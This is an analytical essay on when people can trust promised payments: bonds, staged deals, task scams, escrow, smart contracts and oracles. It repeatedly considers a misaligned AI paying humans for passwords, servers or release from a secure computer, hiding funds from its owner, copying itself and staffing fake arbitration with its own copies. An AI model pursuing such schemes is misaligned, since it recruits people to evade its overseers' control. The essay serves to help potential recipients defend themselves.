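Suppose the counterparty can raise only $6 million for the bond. That would pay 100,000 people in full and leave 900,000 with nothing, or give everyone $6, which is less than the $20 the task cost them. The bond would also deter only small breaches. If the counterparty loses the whole bond at the first proven breach, cheating 50,000 people would save it $3 million and lose it $6 million, but cheating all one million would save it $60 million for the same loss.

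A recipient may not notice that a bond is too small to cover all the counterparty's promises, because she can see only the promise made to her. A $6,000 bond looks ample for a $60 promise, but it covers only 100 such promises, and the counterparty may have shown it to a million people. She needs to know the total promised, which in private deals only the counterparty knows. Someone must also hold the bond and decide when the counterparty has broken its word, which is a separate problem.

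### A promise that works without being paid

A promise can sometimes change what people do without ever falling due. In *The P + epsilon Attack*, Buterin (2015) describes an example that he credits to Andrew Miller. Vitalik Buterin co-founded Ethereum, a blockchain that can run programs. The attack targets SchellingCoin, a scheme in which people vote on whether a statement is true and everyone in the majority earns a reward, P. A voter who expects the others to be truthful can earn the reward by being truthful too.

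Suppose P is $10, there are 1,001 voters, and the statement is false, so the truthful vote is 0. An attacker who wants the result to be 1 promises to pay $11 (P plus a small extra amount, epsilon) to everyone who votes 1, but only if 0 wins.

| | You vote 0 | You vote 1, no bribe | You vote 1, with the bribe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most others vote 0 | $10 | $0 | $11 |
| Most others vote 1 | $0 | $10 | $10 |

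With the bribe on offer, each voter earns more by voting 1, whatever the others do. So everyone votes 1, the voting scheme pays them $10 each, and the attacker owes nothing. He needs only $5,500 to guarantee his promise, because he pays only if 0 wins, and in that case at most 500 people have voted 1.

The voters have to believe the attacker, though. A voter who expects 0 to win gives up a sure $10 for a promised $11, so she has to be about 91% sure of being paid. A promise of $20 would lower that to 50%, at no extra cost to the attacker if the plan worked. Buterin suggests that the attacker could make his promise believable by risking his reputation, using a trusted escrow provider, or putting the money in a smart contract, a program on a blockchain that holds funds and releases them by rules fixed in its code. A bluffer with no money could also succeed if voters believed him, and nobody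 would find out afterwards that he had been bluffing.

The voters could collect both the rewards and the bribes if 501 of them voted 0 and 500 voted 1, but each would still rather vote 1, so the arrangement would fail. Buterin thinks large deposits are a better defence. If each voter deposits $1,000 and loses it by ending up in the minority of a close vote, the attacker has to promise each voter more than $1,000 and show that he has over half a million dollars. Buterin's follow-up, *The Subjectivity / Exploitability Tradeoff* (2015), again describes the attack as one that requires somebody willing to commit a large enough bribe.

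Buterin shows that Bitcoin mining has a similar weakness in theory, though it had survived when he wrote. He suggests that enough miners may act altruistically to leave an attacker unsure of success. But people may be easier to bribe when there are many of them. Newman (2023), in *Decentralization Cheapens Corruptive Majority Attacks*, finds that an attacker can bribe a majority of miners for less than earlier work implied, because each miner's choice hardly affects the outcome and most of the damage falls on others. Someone who receives the same offer as a million other people might reason the same way.

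Funded bribes are already practical in a more ordinary form, in which the briber, unlike Miller's attacker, has to pay for what he gets. *Bribers, Bribers on The Chain, Is Resisting All in Vain?* (2025) presents working programs that pay Ethereum's validators, the participants who vote on its records, to support a rival version of the chain or to leave the network. It puts the best bribe for leaving at 9.23 ether per validator, then about $34,000.

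A misaligned AI could borrow part of Miller's idea by promising to compensate its helpers if its plan fails. It would have to set the money aside in advance, where its owner and the authorities couldn't reach it, because it might be unable to pay after failing. But SchellingCoin rewards its voters when the attack succeeds, whereas the AI's helpers would have to trust the AI to reward them if its plan succeeded, because nobody else would.

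## When do rewards in stages build justified trust?

A recipient can also reduce her exposure by dividing a deal into stages. She does a little work, waits for payment, and does more only if the money arrives. The counterparty doesn't have to pay anything in advance.

### Ten payments of $6

Suppose the two sides split the $60 deal into ten equal stages. Each stage costs the recipient $2, earns her $6 and is worth $10 to the counterparty. If a payment doesn't arrive, she stops. She therefore risks $2 at a time instead of $20, and after the first payment she is $4 ahead, so a later default cannot leave her worse off than when she started.

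The first stage is worth trying even if she is very suspicious. Suppose every honest counterparty pays for all ten stages and every bluffer defaults on the first. She gains $40 from an honest counterparty and loses $2 to a bluffer, so she should try if more than one counterparty in 21 is honest. The undivided deal was worth trying only if more than one in three was honest.

Some bluffers will wait to default until late in the deal, though. If there are n equal stages, defaulting on one saves the counterparty $60/n but costs it the honest profit of $40/n on each stage still to come. With two stages to come, it would give up $80/n to save $60/n, so paying for every stage earns it more than defaulting now. With one stage or none to come, defaulting earns it more. In the ten-stage deal, defaulting on the ninth stage earns it $10, while paying for both the ninth and the tenth earns it $8.

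The counterparty can do better by paying for the ninth stage and defaulting on the tenth, which earns it $14 over those two stages. If the recipient keeps working as long as she is paid, each $6 payment buys the counterparty another act worth $10, so a bluffer does best by paying nine times and defaulting on the tenth. It finishes with $46, compared with $40 for an honest counterparty, and the recipient finishes with $34.

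If she expects this, she will refuse the tenth stage. That makes the ninth stage the last one, and the counterparty has no selfish reason to pay for it either, so she will refuse that too. The same reasoning applies to every earlier stage, so she will refuse the deal from the start.

The argument assumes that both sides are entirely selfish, know which stage is the last, and expect each other to reason backward from it. A real recipient with $2 at risk might well start anyway. Splitting the deal also means that defaulting on the tenth stage saves only $6, so a bond of just over $6, instead of $60, would make payment the better choice. If she can count on payment for the last stage, the argument no longer gives her a reason to refuse the earlier ones.

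Very small stages also have a cost, because she has to check each payment. If each check takes 50 cents' worth of her time, ten stages would cost her $5 and eighty would use up her whole $40 gain.

### When there is no known last stage

A deal cannot unravel from the end if neither side knows where the end is. Suppose that after every stage there is a probability q of another one. The expected number of later stages is q + q² + q³ and so on, which adds up to q/(1 − q). Defaulting saves the counterparty $60/n now and costs it an expected $40/n × q/(1 − q) in later profit. Paying is at least as good as defaulting when

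40q/(1 − q) ≥ 60, which means q ≥ 0.6.

The threshold is the same for a series of undivided $60 deals, because the size of the stages cancels out. Smaller stages only reduce what the recipient loses if the deal goes wrong.

For a misaligned AI, q also depends on whether the AI survives until the next stage. Suppose there is a 90% chance that the work continues after each stage, and a 40% chance each week that the owner finds the AI and shuts it down. If the stages are a week apart, q is 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54, and the AI gains more by cheating. If they are a day apart, the AI has about a 93% chance of surviving each interval, so q is about 0.84 and it gains more by paying. The recipient should therefore prefer short intervals as well as small stages.

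She should also ask whether the counterparty knows more than she does about when the work will end. An AI may know that it will need her for only six more weeks while she expects the work to go on indefinitely. It can then default at what it knows is the last stage, and she gets no warning.

### One act that cannot be divided

In the ten-stage deal, the counterparty gets a tenth of what it wants at each stage. Many things a misaligned AI might want cannot be divided this way. Suppose it pays an engineer $500 for each of ten harmless tasks, then asks for a password and promises $300,000 in return. If anyone finds out, the engineer will lose a job worth $200,000, and the earlier payments come to only $5,000. Once the AI has the password, it may have no further use for the engineer and so nothing to lose by not paying. The ten earlier tasks have not reduced the engineer's risk in handing over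 the password.

Renting the AI a server is easier to divide into stages. If a month's payment does not arrive, the recipient can switch the server off, and the AI loses something it was still using. This protection is incomplete, because the AI may have copied itself elsewhere during the month. But the recipient keeps some control after she has acted, which she would not have after revealing a password, casting a vote or letting the AI out of a secure computer.

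She may also fail to recognise the decisive act. A request for a colleague's phone number can look like one more small job.

### Starting small

The stages need not be equal. A cautious recipient might begin with a very small one and double the size each time.

| How the $60 deal is divided | Her exposure at the first stage | What a default on the last stage saves the counterparty |
|---|---|---|
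| One payment | $20.00 | $60 |
| Four equal stages | $5.00 | $15 |
| Four stages, each double the one before | $1.33 | $32 |
| Ten equal stages | $2.00 | $6 |

Doubling the reward at each stage lets her test the counterparty with less at risk than four equal stages would, but it leaves more than half of the reward until the end. It therefore protects her well against bluffers who default at the first opportunity, but poorly against those who wait.

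Economists have studied this choice in games where one player must decide how far to trust another. *Building trust* (Kartal, Müller and Tremewan, 2021) mentions models by Sobel (1985), Ghosh and Ray (1996) and Watson (1999) in which people also start small, though the settings are quite different. According to *One Step at a Time* (Ye, Zheng and colleagues, 2020), partners in Watson's model must begin with low stakes because either can leave at any time.

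In the model that Kartal and colleagues use, the first mover has the recipient's role and chooses how much to trust. The second mover has the counterparty's role and can return the trust or default. Some second movers are trustworthy and always return it. The rest care only about their own earnings and will default sooner or later. The first mover knows how common each type is but cannot tell which one she has met. In the basic version, one round pays these points:

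| Trust | First mover / second mover if trust is returned | First mover / second mover after a default |
|---|---|---|
| None | 24 / 15 | no decision to make |
| Low | 32 / 22 | 20 / 42 |
| Medium | 44 / 36 | 12 / 72 |
| High | 56 / 42 | 0 / 80 |

If only one second mover in eight is trustworthy, the first mover should begin with low trust. An untrustworthy second mover sometimes returns it, because defaulting now earns him 42 points, while waiting may let him default later for 72. In the equilibrium that Kartal and colleagues describe, he returns low trust with probability 3/11. If a second mover returns low trust, the chance that he is trustworthy therefore rises from 1/8 to 11/32, or about 34%. An untrustworthy second mover always defaults on medium trust, so anyone who returns it must be trustworthy.

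Medium trust is a perfect test in this model only because a cheat gains little by waiting. Defaulting on high trust earns 80 points, compared with 72 for defaulting on medium trust, and second movers value the next round only half as much as the current one. If defaulting on high trust earned 500 points, an untrustworthy player would return medium trust too. Someone testing a stranger rarely knows how much the stranger hopes to gain later.

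Starting small also depends on the relationship having a future. Kartal and colleagues explain that stakes generally cannot build up in a game with a known last round, because the relationship loses value with every round. They cite such an experiment by Brown and colleagues (2004), in which successful employers and workers began with high wages and high effort instead of working up to them.

The threat to stop dealing with a cheat is weaker if the cheat can easily find someone else. Suppose a counterparty deals with one recipient at a time and nobody hears about its defaults. If every new recipient agrees to a full $60 deal at once, the counterparty earns $100 a deal by cheating and $40 by staying honest. If every new recipient first insists on two trial deals a tenth of the size, a cheat earns $4 from each trial by acting honestly, then $100 from the full deal. That averages $36 a deal,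 slightly less than it could earn by staying honest with one recipient for a long time. One trial would not be enough, because the average would be $52.

This protection depends on nearly everyone insisting on trials, since a cheat will look for people who don't. It also assumes that a cheat has to spend time on each trial. An AI running many copies could go through trials with thousands of recipients at once.

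### What small steps did in experiments

Kartal and colleagues tested their model on 684 students in Vienna and Konstanz. Some first movers could choose low, medium or high trust, while others could choose only high trust or none. Each round had a 75% chance of being followed by another with the same partner, and second movers' points were worth a third less each time. One in eight second movers was a computer that always returned trust. In the harshest version, another three in eight were computers that always defaulted, and first movers also gained less when someone returned their trust.

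| Share of the possible gain from cooperation that players achieved | Small steps allowed | High trust or none |
|---|---|---|
| Both players together, basic version | 33% | 46% |
| First movers alone, basic version | 8% | 12% |
| Both players together, harshest version | 13% | 1% |
| First movers alone, harshest version | −1% | −14% |

In the basic version, the option of small steps lowered the players' joint earnings, though the difference for first movers alone was too small to be statistically reliable. Enough second movers were trustworthy that many first movers risked high trust when they had no smaller option, so small steps only delayed the gains. Where cheats were common, most first movers who had to choose between high trust and none chose none, so small steps made some cooperation possible. In two intermediate versions, joint earnings did not differ clearly with and without the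 option of small steps.

A recipient who hears from an unknown AI has no evidence that most such counterparties pay, so she has more reason to think she is in the harshest version. In that version, testing with small steps saved first movers from losses, but on average they only roughly broke even.

Passing a small test was also weak evidence that someone would pass a large one. In the basic version, 59% of the human second movers who met low trust in the first round reciprocated it, but only 24% reciprocated high trust. If everyone who reciprocated high trust would also have reciprocated low trust, about 40% of those who passed the small test would have passed the large one. Some second movers said afterwards that they had copied the trustworthy computer because they hoped for larger stakes.

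Small steps may also reduce goodwill somewhat. Human second movers tended to be more trustworthy when the only choice was high trust or none, and Kartal and colleagues suggest that people who are tested may infer that nobody expects much of them. However, in *Investment Choice Architecture in Trust Games*, Gómez-Miñambres, Schniter and Shields (2019) found that people gave more back when a partner had trusted them fully despite having smaller options. First movers had $10 to send, and the experimenters tripled whatever they sent. Those who sent all $10 got back $13.00 on average if they could have sent any smaller amount, but $10.03 if their only alternative was to send nothing. An honest person may therefore respond better to someone who could have tested them and chose not to. A recipient can't rely on this with a bluffer, who has already decided not to pay.

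Ye and colleagues got a more encouraging result in a game with less temptation to cheat. They put 256 students in Beijing into groups of four. In each round, every member chose whether to contribute a fixed number of points to a common pool. If all four contributed, each got back twice that number. Otherwise, those who had contributed lost their points.

Eighteen groups faced the highest stake, usually 14 points, from the start. Another eighteen played six rounds at 2 points and then jumped to the highest stake. In a further eighteen, the stake rose by 2 points a round until it reached the highest level. In the seventh round, when all the groups faced the highest stake, every member contributed in 12 of the groups whose stake had risen gradually, 6 of those that had jumped, and 3 of those that had started at the highest stake.

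But a player in this game gains nothing by holding back when the other three pay. Raising the stakes slowly helped players overcome the fear that somebody would drop out. A bluffer gains by defaulting on someone who trusts it, so the result is little evidence that small steps would make a bluffer honest. An earlier experiment by Andreoni and Samuelson (2006), which Ye and colleagues discuss, is closer to that problem because its players could gain by cheating a cooperative partner. They played a prisoner's dilemma twice. Putting the larger stake in the second round worked best, but few players cooperated once the stake was high.

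The students in Beijing later moved to new groups and again played for the highest stake. At first, 86% of those whose stakes had risen gradually contributed, compared with 74% of the others. They earned no more than the others, and the gap disappeared in the next round. They had learned to trust their old partners and briefly extended that trust to strangers who had not earned it. They lost at most 14 points each time they made this mistake, but someone who trusts a stranger with her employer's password may not get a chance to correct it.

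In *Incremental Approaches to Establishing Trust*, Kurzban, Rigdon and Wilson (2008) compared a single exchange with repeated exchanges in which investments could only rise, could only fall, or could be any size. Repeated exchanges generally produced more cooperation, and people who could choose seemed to prefer building up gradually. The results were otherwise mixed, so the evidence that people like small steps is stronger than the evidence that small steps help.

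### How task scams use small payments

A bluffer can use stages to win a recipient's confidence. Suppose it pays her $5, $10 and $20 for three small jobs that are worth nothing to it, and then asks her to put $500 at risk. The payments total $35, so the bluffer profits if more than 7% of the people who receive them go on to risk the $500.

How much she should learn from the three payments depends on what share of bluffers would have made them. Suppose she initially thinks half of such counterparties are honest. If every bluffer pays the $35 to get at the $500, her estimate should stay at 50%. If only one bluffer in four does, it should rise to 80%. The probability that a bluffer passes is the test's false pass rate. A larger prize raises it, because more bluffers will then think the $35 worth spending. Paying the $20 shows only that the counterparty expects to gain more than $20 by carrying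 on, whether from honest profits or from her $500.

Task scams follow this pattern. The FTC's *Paying to get paid* (2024), a bulletin from the US consumer protection agency, describes a stranger who texts or messages on WhatsApp to offer online work, such as liking videos or rating product pictures, often in sets of forty tasks. An app shows the worker's commission growing with every click, and many victims report receiving small payouts early on. Then the app asks for a deposit before the worker can finish the next set and collect her supposed earnings. If she hesitates, the scammers may invite her to a group chat where fake workers describe their success. She pays expecting to get the deposit back with her commission, but she receives neither.

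Victims lose their money when they start paying the employer. Until then, a worker has risked only her time, and she may even have made a few dollars. The employer often presents the deposit as another stage of the same job, but it puts her own money at risk, and the small payouts she has received are almost no evidence of whether she will get it back. The FTC advises people never to pay in order to get paid.

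The commission on the screen, which the scammer can set to any figure for free, makes the deposit look like a better bet than it is. Suppose the app asks for $500 and shows earnings of $500. If the worker believes that paying will release both the deposit and the earnings, the deposit seems worthwhile if she thinks a payout is at least 50% likely. If the app shows $4,500, a 10% chance is enough.

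An FTC official told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that most scam victims are "behaving pretty rationally". The early payouts are real, and it is reasonable to trust an employer more after it has paid. But victims overlook that a cheat can also easily afford small payments.

The FTC's latest estimate is about 20,000 task-scam reports in the first half of 2024, up from about 5,000 in all of 2023. Staff read a random sample of 500 job-scam reports for each year and scaled up the share that described task scams, which rose from 5.6% to 38.8%. The true number of victims is probably much higher, because in research the FTC cites, fewer than 5% of mass-market fraud victims complained to the government or the Better Business Bureau.

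Newer official figures cover job scams of all kinds. The FTC (2025) counted more than 105,000 reports in 2024, with losses of over $513 million. Reports rose a further 19% in the first half of 2025, according to *FTC data confirms job offer text scams are 4 times more common* (Merritt, 2025). The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) puts losses to employment fraud at $362.9 million, from 24,688 complaints, but does not list task scams separately. None of these figures shows how many people took the small payouts and left, so we cannot tell from them how often the scheme works.

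A recipient can protect her money by never risking more than she has already received. After receiving $35, she might risk $30, but she would refuse to deposit $500. Earnings that appear only on a screen don't count. If she follows this rule, she cannot lose money overall, and a bluffer that only wants her money cannot profit from her.

The rule protects her less against a misaligned AI, which may want a password or a favour more than it wants $500. Small secret jobs can also put her at more risk, even when she is paid for each one. After ten of them, the AI has ten things it could reveal to her employer, and she may find it harder to refuse the eleventh.

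## What can escrow and smart contracts guarantee?

Splitting a deal into small stages does little for a recipient whose task is a single act, such as handing over a password. She can instead ask for an escrow, in which a third party holds the payment and releases it to her only once she has met a stated condition. The counterparty then can't simply keep the money after she has acted.

Escrow also removes much of the doubt about the counterparty's ability to pay. If the third party already has the $60, it no longer matters whether the counterparty runs out of money. If the counterparty is a misaligned AI and its owner discovers this and deletes it the next day, the deposit would remain, though the owner or a court might try to recover it.

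### How an escrow works

| Step | In the $60 deal | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Deposit | The counterparty sends $60 to the third party, who tells the recipient that it has arrived | The third party lies about the deposit or keeps it |
| Condition | Both sides agree what she must do, and by when | The wording covers less than she thinks |
| Evidence | She does the task and sends proof, such as a photograph | The proof is fake or shows too little |
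| Release | The counterparty approves, and she gets the $60 | The counterparty never replies |
| Dispute | The counterparty objects, and someone decides who gets the $60 | That person makes a mistake or takes a bribe |

The third party's two jobs can be split between a custodian, who holds the money, and a judge, who decides disputes. The recipient's chance of payment now depends mostly on these two. Suppose she thinks there is a 95% chance the custodian will keep the money safe and a 90% chance the judge will side with her if she has done the task. Even if the counterparty disputes every claim, her chance of payment is 0.95 × 0.9, or about 86%, far above the one in three she needs. She can expect to gain about $31 without knowing whether the counterparty is honest.

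A bluffer has a reason to dispute every claim. If the judge wrongly sides with the bluffer one time in ten, each dispute saves it $6 on average. A fee of more than $6 for opening a dispute would make approving the work cheaper than disputing it.

The judge also has to protect the counterparty, because some recipients may claim the money without doing the task. If one false claim in five succeeds, a false claim is worth $12 on average, and 50,000 false claims would cost the counterparty about $600,000. An honest counterparty that deals with a million people will therefore want the judge to require strong evidence. But stricter requirements make the judge more likely to turn down someone who did the work.

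A good escrow also specifies what happens if a party stops responding. Suppose the counterparty is an AI, and its owner shuts it down the day after the recipient acts. She still gets her $60 if the custodian pays unless somebody objects within two days, but she may wait forever if the custodian needs the AI's approval first.

An escrow custodian can keep a lot of discretion over the money it holds, as it does on Upwork, a large marketplace for freelance work. According to ConductAtlas' *Upwork Terms of Service* (2026), the custodian releases the money for a fixed-price job when the client approves a stage of the work. Dee S (2024), a user of Upwork's forum, quoted another clause that lets the custodian return the money to the payer if it believes, in its "sole discretion", that someone has committed fraud or another illegal act.

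Such a clause could easily apply to a secret deal with a misaligned AI, because the AI may have stolen the money or its owner may demand it back. If the recipient did something wrong to earn the money, she can't safely use the dispute step either. To prove that she handed over her employer's password, for example, she would have to confess to the judge, who might report her. A respectable custodian is likely to refuse such a deal, so one who accepts is more likely to be a thief.

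### A custodian that took the deposits

Once the money is in escrow, the commitment problem moves to the custodian, which earns a small fee for paying the recipient but could keep $60 by not paying her. Suppose it charges 2% and handles $60 million of deposits a month. Its fees would be $1.2 million a month, so it would take more than four years to earn the $60 million it could steal in a day.

Evolution, an online black market that opened in January 2014, held buyers' bitcoin in escrow until their drugs or other goods arrived. It earned a reputation for reliability. In March 2015 its two administrators closed the site and disappeared with the deposits, which press reports put at about $12 million. The buyers and sellers knew the administrators only as Verto and Kimble, and could not go to court.

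Honest service had attracted more deposits, which made the final theft more profitable, much as a bluffer in a staged deal gains by paying until the largest stage and then defaulting. A licensed custodian with a known address and insurance has more to lose by running away. A recipient still has to check that she is dealing with the licensed company, since swindlers set up fake escrow sites.

Honest custodians can also fail to pay. *Escrow release is now fully automatic*, a notice from the job platform dealwork.ai, reports that workers could go unpaid indefinitely even after clients approved their work. One program marked the contract complete and another released the money. If the second program was down when the contract was marked complete, it never retried the payment. The platform now checks for stuck contracts every 15 minutes.

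### Two signatures out of three

The parties can make theft harder by dividing control of the money. On Bitcoin and many other blockchains, a deposit can be set up so that moving it requires any two of three keys. The recipient holds one key, the counterparty holds another, and an arbiter holds the third.

If both parties are satisfied, they sign together and the arbiter does nothing. If the counterparty refuses to pay or disappears, the recipient sends her evidence to the arbiter, and they both sign to release the money to her. If she never does the task, the arbiter and the counterparty sign a refund. The arbiter can't take the deposit alone, because that would need a second signature.

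This protects her against an arbiter who tries to steal the money alone, but much less against one who colludes with the counterparty. After she has acted, the counterparty can offer the arbiter $30 to sign a refund, and each of them will be $30 better off than if she had received the $60. The counterparty may also be the arbiter. An AI could easily set up a convincing arbitration service with its own website and a staff made up of copies of itself, and it would then hold two of the three keys. She should choose the arbiter herself, or at least insist on one who was in business long before the offer arrived.

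Without an arbiter, the two parties could lock the money so that releasing it required both signatures. The counterparty could then refuse to sign unless she accepted $10 instead of $60. She may well give in, because she has already put in $20 worth of time and trouble, and $10 is better than nothing.

### Why strangers generally need a third party

Computer scientists have long studied whether two strangers can exchange things fairly by themselves, so that either both end up with what they wanted or neither does. Even and Yacobi (1980) found in *Relations Among Public Key Signature Systems* that no fixed sequence of messages can guarantee fairness when two people sign a contract at a distance.

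When two people swap digital files by sending messages in turn, one of them always has a chance to cheat. At the start neither can read the other's file, and at the end both can, so one message must be the first that lets somebody read the other person's file. The sender learns nothing from sending it, so she still can't read the file she wants. If the receiver stops at that point, he has both files and she has only her own. Changing the order or number of messages changes who can cheat and when, but doesn't remove the chance.

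Pagnia and Gärtner (1999), in *On the Impossibility of Fair Exchange without a Trusted Third Party*, reached the same conclusion for exchange in general. They showed that a perfectly fair method without a third party would also let computers agree on a common decision even when messages may arrive arbitrarily late and one computer may fail. Earlier work had proved that agreement is impossible under those conditions.

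These results rule out a guarantee, but two strangers can come close to one. If each reveals a file one small piece at a time, the one who stops first is only slightly ahead, like a counterparty that defaults on one of ten equal stages. *Optimistic Protocols for Fair Exchange* (Asokan, Schunter and Waidner, 1997) describes exchanges in which the third party steps in only when something goes wrong, as the arbiter with the third key does.

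However, a third party can only hand over what it has. It can hold $60, but it can't hold protection that a counterparty expects to be able to provide after taking power.

### When code holds the money

A smart contract on a blockchain can hold the $60 in place of a human custodian. Nobody, including the contract's author, can take the money early unless the contract's rules allow it.

Xu (2026), in *The Agent Economy*, makes a strong case for smart contracts between AI agents. Courts cannot meaningfully punish an agent, so Xu proposes that the contract should serve as agreement, escrow and court. In Xu's example, an agent buying a computation deposits the money, and the agent selling it submits a cryptographic proof that it has done the computation. The contract checks the proof and pays the seller, so neither agent has to trust the other.

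This is consistent with the results on fair exchange, because the blockchain is a third party. Thousands of computers that neither side controls keep the same record and run the same program. The parties have to trust most of them to keep doing so, which on a large blockchain is usually safer than trusting Verto and Kimble.

Xu's example works because a computer can check the result. A smart contract can read only the data on its own blockchain, and most tasks a counterparty might want a person to do happen elsewhere.

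| Condition for payment | How the contract finds out |
|---|---|
| $500 has reached a certain address on the same blockchain | It checks the record |
| Noon on Friday has passed | It checks the blockchain's clock |
| Somebody has published the text that matches a certain hash | It calculates the hash and compares |
| The recipient has delivered a parcel | Someone has to report it |
| She has kept a server running for a month | Someone, or a monitoring program, has to report it |
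| She has told nobody about the deal | Probably nobody can know |

A hash is a short code that a computer calculates from a text or file. Anybody can calculate the hash from the text, but it is practically impossible to find a matching text, which cryptographers call a preimage, from the hash alone. Anyone who publishes a preimage therefore almost certainly knew it all along.

Two strangers can use a hash and a deadline to trade information without a human judge. In 2016 the Bitcoin developer Gregory Maxwell bought the solution to a large Sudoku from Sean Bowe for 0.1 bitcoin, then about $40. Bowe encrypted the solution and sent it to Maxwell with the hash of the key that would unlock it. He also sent a zero-knowledge proof that the encrypted file held a correct solution and that its key matched the hash. The proof revealed neither the solution nor the key. Maxwell then locked the money so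 that Bowe could collect it by publishing the key, and Maxwell could take it back if Bowe did not do so in time. Bowe published the key to get paid, and Maxwell used it to read the solution.

In *Zero-Knowledge Contingent Payments Revisited* (2017), Campanelli, Gennaro and colleagues showed that a dishonest buyer in this scheme could tamper with the proof's setup and learn part of the solution without paying.

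A smart contract can check a Sudoku solution, or a file whose hash the buyer already knows, because each has an exact test of success. Most human acts, such as persuading a manager to approve a purchase, have no such test, so the contract can keep the money safe, but somebody else has to signal when to release it.

### Who reports what happened?

A smart contract's oracle is the person or system that tells it what happened in the outside world. Like a judge, the oracle determines which side gets the deposit, so a dishonest one can give all of it to the wrong side without changing the code.

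Services that advertise payment by code often still rely on a party outside the contract to decide who gets paid. HUMAN Protocol, a system for paying people to do online tasks, invites users to trust code instead of a company. By its own description, one oracle checks and records the work, another calculates who should get paid, and the contract releases the money. Moltlaunch's *How escrow works* describes a market where people hire AI agents. A smart contract holds the client's deposit and pays the agent if the client approves the work or does not respond within 24 hours. If there is a dispute, the contract pays the agent if an administrator decides in the agent's favour.

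Glama lists a small job market for AI agents that has no judge. The market's software confirms that the right person sent the right sum to the right worker, then marks the job as settled. According to the documentation, this mark is not evidence that the worker delivered anything or that the work was good. The market also has no escrow, because its designers did not think anybody could keep a judge honest.

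A crowd can also serve as an oracle. Polymarket, a site where people bet on future events, leaves disputed results to a vote by holders of a digital token called UMA. Each holder's vote is weighted by the tokens they have committed, and those who vote with the majority earn rewards while the others lose a little. This system closely resembles SchellingCoin, the voting scheme that Buterin showed could be attacked with a bribe.

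In March 2025, Polymarket had about $7 million of bets on whether Ukraine would agree to a minerals deal with Donald Trump before April. Around March 25, token holders voted to settle the market as "yes", although the two governments did not sign a minerals agreement until April 30. According to press reports, one large holder cast about 5 million tokens from three accounts, roughly a quarter of all the votes. Polymarket acknowledged that the result went against its users' expectations and its own clarification of the rules, but it gave no refunds, saying the market had not failed.

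Critics called the vote an attack on the oracle, but a quarter of the votes is not a majority, so many other holders must have voted the same way. Some may have thought the two sides had agreed in principle. Others may have voted "yes" because they expected it to win, which is a weakness of any scheme that rewards voting with the majority. In either case, the smart contracts followed their code and paid the people who had bet on "yes".

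The incentive to corrupt an oracle depends on how much money a single ruling controls. If it costs $5 million to swing a vote, nobody will do it for a $60 deal. But suppose a single vote decides whether the counterparty must pay $60 each to a million recipients who have done their part. The counterparty could then spend $5 million on votes to save $60 million. A million separate rulings would be harder to corrupt, but somebody would have to examine a million sets of evidence.

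### Trusting code that she cannot read

Anyone can inspect a smart contract, but most people can't understand it. *The Art of The Scam* (Torres, Steichen and State, 2019) studies Ethereum contracts written to deceive people who read the code. Such a contract, called a honeypot, appears to have a mistake that lets a visitor take the money it holds. The visitor has to send some money first, and gets nothing back.

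One type appears to pay out everything in the contract to anyone who sends at least as much as it already holds. A visitor sees that the contract holds $100 and sends $100, expecting to get back $200. But Ethereum adds her payment to the contract's balance before the program runs, so the program compares her $100 with $200 and keeps the money for its author. In another type, the author puts a long row of blank spaces before the line that takes the money, so that a website displaying the code shows that line far beyond the right edge of the window.

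Torres and colleagues searched more than 2 million contracts with a program that recognises eight such tricks. It identified 690 honeypots, and a manual check suggested that about 87% of its findings were correct. They counted 240 victims, from whom the honeypots' creators took more than $90,000. The sum is small partly because the tricks work only on people who know enough to spot the apparent mistake. A bluffer could deceive a recipient who can't read code more easily, by giving her a false description of the contract.

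She could ask a programmer, or an AI system from a company unconnected to the offer, to read the contract for her. Besides the rule for paying her, the reader would have to check whether the contract lets its owner replace the rules later, as some do, and whether the program on the blockchain matches the text on the counterparty's website. She also needs to know who acts as the oracle, reporting to the contract that she has done the task, because even a perfectly written contract won't protect her if the counterparty fills that role itself.

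The company that issues the money may be able to freeze it. Circle, which issues the digital dollar USDC, can do this at any address. In 2022, after the US government sanctioned Tornado Cash, a service for hiding the source of payments, Circle froze USDC at the service's addresses. A recipient whose $60 of USDC is in a smart contract still has to trust Circle not to freeze it, and Circle would have an obvious reason to freeze money that an AI had stolen.

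### What the escrow at RentAHuman did not cover

RentAHuman, a marketplace where AI agents hire people, combines several of these problems. Hirers pay through an escrow, which they can fund by card or in USDC, according to API Evangelist's *Rentahuman* (2026). *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans* examined 303 of the site's job listings in February 2026.

Of these listings, 99 came through channels built for software and the other 204 through the ordinary website. This split is only a rough guide to how many came from AI agents, because people can also post through the software channels and an agent can operate a web browser. Workers had less information, because the site's data labelled the employer as "human" in 300 of the 303 listings, including all 99 from the software channels. One account posted jobs under three names, "User", "Claude" and "AnalogLabor".

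To see what it was like for a worker, one of the researchers applied for a job that involved following an Instagram page. The researcher followed the page and sent a screenshot with the application, but nobody accepted the application or paid the researcher. The employer gained a follower without breaking the escrow's rules, because it owed money only to workers it had accepted.

An employer could do this on a large scale. One campaign in the sample offered 500 places at $1 each. If all the applicants followed the page to support their applications, the employer could have gained 500 followers without paying.

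How often this happens is unclear. Of 37 listings with the status "completed", 35 had no accepted worker. The researchers take this as a sign of widespread cheating, but some employers may have changed their minds or found somebody elsewhere. The study's other figures conflict, so they don't settle the question. It gives 50,953 applications in one place and 29,953 in another. It also reports that nearly all the listings had filled at least some of their places, but that more than half were still open and under 1% of places had been filled. The reporter in Ars Technica's *I spent two days gigging at RentAHuman* (2026) also earned nothing, though that was in the site's first two weeks.

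The site now gives some workers better protection. Its instructions for AI agents, which Pkg Stats' *rentahuman-mcp* reproduces, distinguish hiring a particular person from posting a public listing. An agent that hires a particular person through an ordinary account must deposit the money first. If the agent then does nothing, the worker gets paid two days after the deadline. If it opens a dispute, the money stays frozen until the site's administrators decide. Open Skill Index's *Skills rentahuman*, a copy of separate instructions for agents, describes the same rules.

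Three gaps remain. Business accounts skip the deposit and pay only after someone confirms that the work is complete, so their workers again rely on a promise. The instructions don't mention a deposit for public listings. And when a public listing asks for photographs, videos or documents, workers upload their files instead of applying, so they hand over the work before anyone has agreed to pay for it, much as the researcher did.

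According to RentAHuman's homepage, the hirer normally reviews the proof, approves the work and then releases the payment. A worker who wants the protection of the escrow should therefore do no useful work until she has been hired by name and the site has confirmed a deposit. If the hirer asks for a sample, she can send a piece of earlier work.

She also has to rely on a very small company. Y Combinator, one of its investors, lists a team of three people in its profile *RentAHuman*. If a single counterparty hired a million workers and 1% of the deals ended in dispute, the company would have 10,000 cases to decide. It can also turn workers away. When the JURIST commentator signed up from Iran, he was told that the site's jobs were not available in his country.

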